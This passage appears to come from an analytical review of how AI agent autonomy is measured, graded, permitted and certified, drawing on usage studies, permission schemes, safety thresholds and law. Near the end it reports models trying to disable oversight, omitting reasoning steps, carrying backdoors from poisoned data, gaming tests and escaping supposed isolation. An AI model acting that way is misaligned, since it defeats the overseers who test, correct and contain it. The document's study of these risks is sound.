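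A typical session had about four turns, and each prompt led to about ten actions on average. At the interruption rates from February, and assuming that turns are independent, about 19% of new users' four-turn sessions and 31% of experienced users' would include an interruption. Claude took about 16 actions per turn when it made most of the planning decisions, and about eight when the user kept control of execution.

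The agent also did more work per prompt for users who knew the subject better. A novice's prompt led to about five actions and an expert's to about 12, which is 140% more. After the researchers adjusted for the type and value of the work, the user's occupation, the month and the model family, each of the four steps from novice to expert added only 9%, or about 41% in total. Much of the raw difference therefore comes from what experts work on. The remaining difference still supports Anthropic's view that autonomy depends partly on the user, because the same agent does more by itself for someone who can give it precise directions.

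The June study leaves out non-interactive use, such as agents that run in automated processes without anyone typing prompts. Anthropic describes this as a substantial share of activity, so the figures probably overstate human involvement across all use. A model again classified each session, and its classifications agreed with a stronger model's in the majority of cases, which is a low standard for accuracy.

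### 250,000 conversations

Outside researchers have also studied Anthropic's data. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) analysed 249,834 conversations from 25 April to 9 May 2026 on the Claude.ai chatbot. They used the Human Agency Scale, on which a higher number means more human involvement. The person led and the AI assisted (H4) in 72% of the conversations, and the AI worked alone or with minimal input (H1 or H2) in 18.2%.

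The second share varied greatly with the task. It was 58.7% for making presentations, 53.3% for converting documents and 42.9% for making spreadsheets, but only 4.9% for personal medical guidance and 4.2% for fixing household electronics. A chatbot cannot physically handle a device, so the last figure may reflect that limit more than the user's wish for control.

People were also more involved when more was at stake. Conversations about high-stakes tasks had nearly twice as many turns as those about trivial ones, and people used the output unchanged in 13% of them, compared with 21% for trivial tasks. Anthropic's tool-call data showed less human involvement in complex work, but the two results need not conflict, since complex tasks don't always have high stakes.

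The 72% is the share of conversations in which the person led, while the 73% is the share of tool calls with any apparent human involvement, so their closeness is a coincidence. Shao and colleagues excluded Claude Code and Anthropic's other agent products, so their study describes how people use a chatbot and is only indirect evidence about agents.

Their labels also came from a model. For each characteristic, they compared the model's labels with their own on ten public conversations. The model was initially right 56% of the time, and they revised its instructions until it got all ten right. Because they tuned the instructions on those conversations, the perfect score is weak evidence of how accurate the model would be on new ones. Even ten correct labels on ten new conversations would be compatible with a true accuracy of about 70%. They also tried the labels on 10,000 more conversations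 to see whether the categories separated them, but this didn't test whether each label was correct.

### Code changes at Google DeepMind

According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on the model of that name, AI wrote most of the production code at Google DeepMind, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The share of work done by AI is therefore different from its autonomy. The 88% includes changes where a human wrote one sentence of instructions as well as changes where a human rewrote half the code.

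In November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described AI's help in building its successors as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, 2026). This is compatible with the 88%, because AI can speed up research a great deal while people still direct it. The figure would count only against a claim that the research already runs by itself.

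### Intervention and loop-completion rates

A more formal way to count human involvement comes from Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Molecular LLM Agents*, a paper on agents that design and test molecules. They define the mandatory human-intervention rate as

$$R_{\text{H}} = \frac{N_{\text{gate}}}{N_{\text{decision}}},$$

where $N_{\text{decision}}$ is the number of consequential decisions in the work and $N_{\text{gate}}$ is the number of mandatory human gates. A gate is a point where the ordinary work cannot continue unless a person intervenes, such as a required check before a robot starts an experiment. Monitoring, emergency stops and later inspection don't count.

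The loop-completion rate measures how often the agent gets through a whole cycle of action and feedback without such a gate:

$$R_d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} C_d(A, \tau_i).$$

$C_d(A, \tau_i)$ is 1 if agent $A$ completes a loop of type $d$ in run $\tau_i$ with no mandatory gate inside it, and 0 otherwise. In a computational loop, the agent uses the results of calculations or simulations to decide what to do next. In a physical loop, it also carries out a real experiment and responds to what happens. In a scientific-agenda loop, it also uses the accumulated evidence to choose new questions.

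Suppose an agent searches for a molecule that binds to a protein, and a chemist must approve any simulation above a cost limit. Over ten runs with eight consequential decisions each, the chemist gives 12 approvals, so $R_{\text{H}} = 12/80 = 15\%$. If all 12 fall in four of the runs, and the agent completes its loop in five of the other six, the computational loop-completion rate is $5/10 = 50\%$. If the approvals are spread out so that every run needs at least one, that rate is zero, while $R_{\text{H}}$ is still 15%. A developer who reported only one of these rates would leave out much of how the two sets of runs differ.

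Li and colleagues derive levels from the same loops. An agent that closes none is at L1, and each type of loop it closes raises it by one level, up to L4. Its level in a field is the highest it reaches in a large enough share of runs, so the agent with the 50% rate is at L2 if the required share is half and at L1 if it is 80%. Each type of loop includes the ones below it, so an agent cannot fail one level and pass a higher one, which Wang and colleagues' rule for task complexity allows. AutoLabs, which writes and corrects laboratory protocols, stays at L2 because a person must verify each protocol before the equipment runs. Li and colleagues found no system at L4. They assigned these levels from published demonstrations and did not calculate the two rates for any system.

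Both rates depend on what counts as a consequential decision. If another evaluator counted 16 decisions per run in the example instead of eight, $R_{\text{H}}$ would fall to 7.5% with no change in the agent. It is also unclear whether it counts as a mandatory gate when an agent chooses to ask its user a question and waits for the answer.

The choice of measure can matter even more. Suppose a developer switches off approvals, gives a coding agent one instruction, interrupts once to correct it and then lets it finish. The session has two turns, 12 consequential decisions and one code change.

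| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Turns that the user interrupted | 1 of 2 (50%) |
| Code changes that a human steered | 1 of 1 (100%) |
| Mandatory gates per consequential decision | 0 of 12 (0%) |

The last measure describes what the agent's permissions required, and the first two describe what the user did.

### Self-assessed levels

Developers can also judge for themselves how autonomous their agents are. The ZGCM Team's *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on a small open language model, describes how its researchers used agents throughout the model's development. Nine core contributors each rated 11 kinds of task on a scale from L1 to L5, and the team then agreed on a level for each. At L1, AI helps with single steps. At L3, people approve consequential decisions. At L4, the agent plans and carries out the work by itself within objectives set by people, and at L5 it also sets the research objectives.

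| Task | Contributors' ratings | Agreed level |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment | One L2, eight L4 | L4 |
| Model evaluation | One L1, one L3, seven L4 | L3 |
| Data acquisition | One L1, two L2, six L4 | L3 |
| Model architecture | Two L1, six L2, one L3 | L2 |

Experiments and monitoring also reached L4, and the design of learning algorithms was at L2. The other five tasks were at L3. Only one of the 99 ratings was L5.

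A company-wide figure like Google DeepMind's 88% cannot show such differences between tasks. But the levels in *ZGCM-1* are opinions, as the team acknowledges, and the contributors sometimes disagreed widely. The team settled on L3 for data acquisition, a level that no contributor had chosen. It also chose L3 for model evaluation, which seven of the nine had rated L4. The lower level fits the team's account of building an evaluation suite, where human experts had to settle disagreements and approve substantive changes. The contributors were also rating a workflow that they had built themselves.

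The levels don't measure how often people stepped in. The team's agents submitted training jobs and read logs through a shared computing platform, so the platform's records might show how many experiments ran from start to finish without a person stepping in. An intervention rate for each of the 11 tasks would test the L4 grades better than another round of ratings.

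## What the grades are used for: permissions, certificates and safety thresholds

Records of use show how much autonomy people give their agents, but not how much they should give them. A company can use grades to decide what an agent may do. An outside body could use them to vouch for an agent to people who haven't tested it. AI developers use them to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. These decisions require different kinds of grade.

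| Use | Question | Grade it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | What may this agent do here? | What it can do, combined with the cost of its mistakes |
| Certificate | Will it ever act with less user involvement than stated? | A maximum that holds in every case |
| Safety threshold | Could this model make serious harm much more likely? | What it can do, including with easily available help |

### Setting permission below capability

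Zheng and colleagues first grade what a system can do, from C1 (it returns a result when called) to C5 (it runs a whole operation independently). They grade its permission separately, and that level can be no higher than the capability grade.

| Permission | Person's part | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | "Hands on" | Single tasks, each time a person calls it |
| A2 | "Instructions on" | Recommend, while people act |
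| A3 | "Eyes on" | Act under supervision, if someone approves the action, can reverse it or has another safeguard |
| A4 | "Mind on" | Pursue a goal within fixed limits, without approval of each step |
| A5 | "Mind off" | Make operational decisions under policies that people set beforehand |

Reviewers choose a level at which the company accepts the risk. If $c$ is the capability level, the highest permission they can grant is

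$$\max\{a \le c \mid \text{the risk at level } a \text{ is acceptable}\}.$$

If the risk is unacceptable even at A1, the company has to redesign the application.

One of ExxonMobil's systems helps engineers who review about 20,000 written reports from oil and gas fields each year. It searches databases, reads equipment drawings and calculates what size of equipment a well needs. It can plan and use tools to complete tasks that people define, which makes it C3, so it could have permission up to A3. The company allows it only A2 because nobody can check its conclusions against an independent record, interpreting them often depends on an engineer's experience, and installing a wrongly sized part down a well cannot be undone. At A2, a mistake is a bad recommendation that an engineer may still catch. A stronger model could raise the system to C4, but installing the wrong part would still be irreversible.

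The drilling-data system described earlier has a higher permission grade, A3, partly because the company can verify and reverse its repairs. But Zheng and colleagues also warn that an unsupervised repair could introduce silent errors. The company can't reverse errors it hasn't noticed, so the repairs are reversible in practice only while someone is checking them.

The ceiling is sometimes too strict. Zheng and colleagues write that a less capable system may receive greater freedom within a narrow scope, but their table limits a C1 system to A1, where a person must start every task. Feng and colleagues' calculator-only agent, which runs unsupervised in the background, would break that rule while doing little harm. The scheme also depends on the company's own questionnaire for judging risk, and Zheng and colleagues leave the question of how much reviewers' judgements differ to later work. The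 two deployments show that a company can apply the scheme, but they don't show whether two companies would assign the same level to the same system.

### Permissions that change with conditions

A permission can become unsafe even if the agent has not changed. *ARC* therefore attaches conditions to each permission it gives a robot. If the robot fails to meet them, its permission is suspended and drops one level without waiting for a human decision. *ARC* also limits some permissions by type of work. On a scale where A5 is full autonomy, a robot that physically assists people can have at most A2, with live supervision.

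*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, published in November 2026, applies a similar idea to a trading agent but defines its own levels. At A0 the agent only observes. At A1 it analyses and proposes orders but cannot place them, and at A2 it can place them after a person approves. At A3 it trades by itself within limits, and at A4 it can also delegate some of its authority to other agents.

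The agent's owner sets a maximum, and software works out how much of it the current evidence justifies. Evidence counts only if it is still valid and applies to present conditions. For example, a test from a calm market can still be valid but reveal little about how the agent will trade in a crash.

In one experiment, the owner capped orders at $30,000 each, and the initial policy let the agent place live orders of up to $10,000 at A3. When the simulated market entered a state that the agent's tests had not covered, the software cut the agent to A1, where it could only propose orders of up to $1,000 for a practice account. The model, tools and login details stayed the same, so the agent's capabilities did not change. When the market returned to normal, the software restored the agent's permission.

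With the same evidence and the same change in the market, a more risk-tolerant policy left the agent at A3, with permission to place live orders of up to $5,000. The level therefore reflects the owner's risk tolerance as well as the evidence about the agent. In another test, the agent received authorization for an order just before its permissions were reduced and submitted the order afterwards. The software rejected the order before it reached the simulated broker.

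These tests show that the rules work once the software has registered a change. The experimenter supplied the changes, so the results do not show whether the software would detect a real market disruption in time.

### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates for people who encounter an agent online and, unlike a company that sets its own agent's permissions, don't know its tools and can't supervise it. A certificate is a digital document that gives the highest level at which an agent can operate, from L1 (the user operates it) to L5 (the user only observes). It applies to one set of technical specifications, such as the model, prompts and tools, and to one environment. Other developers and agents could read it in the agent's metadata.

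The issuer would be a third party, which could be a government body such as the UK AI Security Institute, a nonprofit such as METR, or a company. The developer would give the issuer a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", an argument, with evidence, that the agent behaves at a certain level and no higher. The idea comes from safety cases, in which a developer argues that a system is safe in a particular setting. The issuer would then run private tests and either grant the certificate or ask the developer to revise the agent or the case.

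Certificates could help people who combine agents from different developers. Agents that are all at L1 wait for someone to give them work, while agents that are all at L5 may communicate so little that the whole system is hard to steer or audit.

A new tool or environment can invalidate a certificate. For example, an agent that gains a tool for editing a database should ask for approval in new situations. The developer would have to apply again, though Feng and colleagues expect minor updates to go through faster. This process suits an agent in a fixed office program better than one that uses the web, which changes every day even if the developer does nothing. A certificate would also have to cover the user's settings, since an OpenClaw user can raise the agent's level by choosing "allow always".

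### What a certifier could not yet prove

Feng and colleagues' test, assisted evaluation, finds the least help an agent needs to succeed, whereas a certificate requires a level of autonomy that the agent never exceeds. For example, an agent that must ask before each purchase may be able to shop alone, so to certify it at L4, the issuer has to establish that it will always ask.

A finite number of tests cannot establish that. If an agent skips a required request with probability $p$ in each run, the chance of seeing no violation in $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

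$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 300 test runs without a violation, a violation rate of 1% is still plausible. If people ran the agent 10,000 times a day, that rate would mean 100 violations a day. The calculation assumes the agent behaves the same way in tests as in use. Anthropic's safety policy acknowledges that AI systems may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing.

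A firm limit in the software is better evidence than a sample of the agent's behaviour. If the payment tool cannot run without a code that only the user receives, and the agent has no other way to pay, the issuer can verify the limit by inspecting that mechanism. But L4 requires approval for "consequential" actions in general, and software can block only the actions that someone has listed. An issuer today could therefore reasonably certify that a particular version cannot make payments without approval, but not that the agent will never exceed L4.

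### Autonomy as a trigger for stronger safeguards

Feng and colleagues note that several developers, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, use the ability to complete certain long tasks autonomously as a risk threshold. Among these tasks, AI research matters most, because an AI that improves AI could speed the development of every other dangerous capability.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, has a threshold for automated research and development that the company can meet in two ways. The first is that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" of progress, which requires that

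- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the rate of progress without significant AI help, and
- automation is plausibly a substantial cause, so that the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

The company must use as its baseline both the rate it would expect without that help and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In the policy's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, a ninefold gain. A year at double the rate would bring an 81-fold gain ($9^2$), not an 18-fold one. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress.

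The first test sets a high bar for what AI can do without human help. The second measures the pace of a whole company, so a company could pass it even if people still directed every experiment. Another threshold in the policy, for AI that could commit sabotage, depends on what a system can do, its access to sensitive assets and how heavily people rely on it, so a capability grade alone could not show whether a company had reached it.

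On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the research threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, Anthropic had stated in its safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model did not meet the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the safety report covers a single model and the filing concerns the direction of the company's research.

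Outside evidence supports part of the determination. METR spent about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with much of the speed-up due to AI (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, outside research group says*). However, Anthropic's test covers capabilities as a whole and uses a baseline that excludes significant AI contributions. The previous year's progress may include such contributions. METR's estimate therefore makes Anthropic's forecast more credible but doesn't confirm that the company has already met the test.

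A forecast gives more time to prepare, but outsiders cannot check it the way they could check a measured result. Anthropic also has mixed incentives. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's October filing as a business plan built on AI that improves AI, without which the company expects to lose to its rivals. On that reading, the threshold marks both a danger and a commercial goal.

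Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. The company dropped its earlier pledge to pause training in such cases, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. It now plans measures such as ambitious security research, risk reports with outside review, and logs of all critical AI development work. Its recommendations for the whole industry are stricter and include a strong argument that even insiders with full access could not use the models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic does not promise to meet these recommendations on its own.

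### Whether one approval makes an agent safer

Feng and colleagues object that thresholds counting only unaided success treat an agent that needs one click of approval as safer than one that needs none. Whether it is safer depends on the danger. The objection is right if the danger is a criminal user, who will give the approval. If the danger is that the agent acts against its user's wishes, the approval step gives the user a chance to stop it, at least when the user understands the request. Defenders of the thresholds can also argue that needing approval limits how many agents people can run. If 1,000 agents each need one approval an hour, and a careful approval takes a minute, about 17 people have to work without a break.

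Evaluators can meet the objection and keep a simple threshold by approving every request automatically during the test. An agent that needs only a click of approval to succeed then passes. Anthropic's acceleration test avoids the problem because it counts faster progress however people and agents divide the work. Neither remedy covers an agent that needs a single piece of expert advice, so Feng and colleagues' broader recommendation, to examine how much help an agent needs, still applies.

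### "Varying levels of autonomy" in law

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems, which Article 3 describes as machine-based systems "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". The Act explains autonomy as some degree of independence from human involvement, but it does not number the levels or specify how to measure them. An agent at L1 and one at L5 can therefore both be AI systems under the Act. The Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems to suit their level of autonomy, but a developer cannot look up which oversight goes with which level.

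Soder, Smakman and colleagues wrote in *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) that it was not yet clear how existing AI rules would classify agents. They proposed five levels of autonomy for deciding who is liable when an agent causes harm. Users would be mainly responsible at levels 1 to 3, and responsibility would shift towards developers at levels 4 and 5. They based the proposal on British law on self-driving cars, which holds the maker or software developer responsible for how a car drives itself, rather than the person in the driver's seat.

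This could encourage developers to add approval steps, but also make users careless with highly autonomous agents if they expect someone else to pay. Soder and colleagues therefore want users to remain responsible for choosing an agent sensibly. They note that a self-driving car needs official authorization to use British roads, while agents have no equivalent. They also acknowledge that nobody has a reliable way to assign the levels, which a court would need before basing a judgment on one.

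### Whether to build fully autonomous agents

Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025), in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, want to permanently rule out full autonomy, which they define as a system's ability to develop its own objectives without responsible human oversight. They argue that such a system could replace its assigned goal with one that threatens humanity, and they cite experiments in which advanced models tried to disable oversight after researchers had strongly nudged them to pursue a goal. They add that models may leave important steps out of their written reasoning and that attackers can plant hidden behaviour with fewer than 50 corrupted training examples, both of which a person might catch.

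The cited rise in reported AI incidents, from under 100 to over 600 after ChatGPT's release, is weaker evidence. ChatGPT was then a chatbot with little autonomy, and its popularity alone would have produced more reports.

The main argument for full autonomy is that people slow agents down. If an agent could speed up medical research, each wait for approval would delay that research. Feng and colleagues add that a user's corrections may make very complex work worse. Adewumi and colleagues reply that without a role, people would have nothing meaningful to contribute. This is a reason to value human work, but it does not show that the results would be better with people involved. Other defenders of full autonomy argue that a truly autonomous agent would have to be ethical, because acting rationally means acting on universal moral principles. Adewumi and colleagues answer that humans are autonomous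 and often behave badly, which is a fair reply unless "truly autonomous" already means "ethical".

The two sides often mean different things by full autonomy. Feng and colleagues' L5 agent pursues a goal set by its user, who can switch it off. It need not develop objectives of its own, so Adewumi and colleagues' definition may not cover it. Adewumi and colleagues also leave developers to decide what responsible oversight involves in each case. They would permit many L5 agents if an off switch and an activity log are enough, but none if a person must be able to correct the agent as it works.

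*ARC* defines full autonomy for robots but offers no way to qualify for it, because the available evidence cannot yet support it. This middle position fits what certifiers can prove today better than a permanent ban or a general permission does, and it can change if the evidence improves. The usual exception for agents in closed environments needs the same caution, because supposedly isolated agents attacked Hugging Face.
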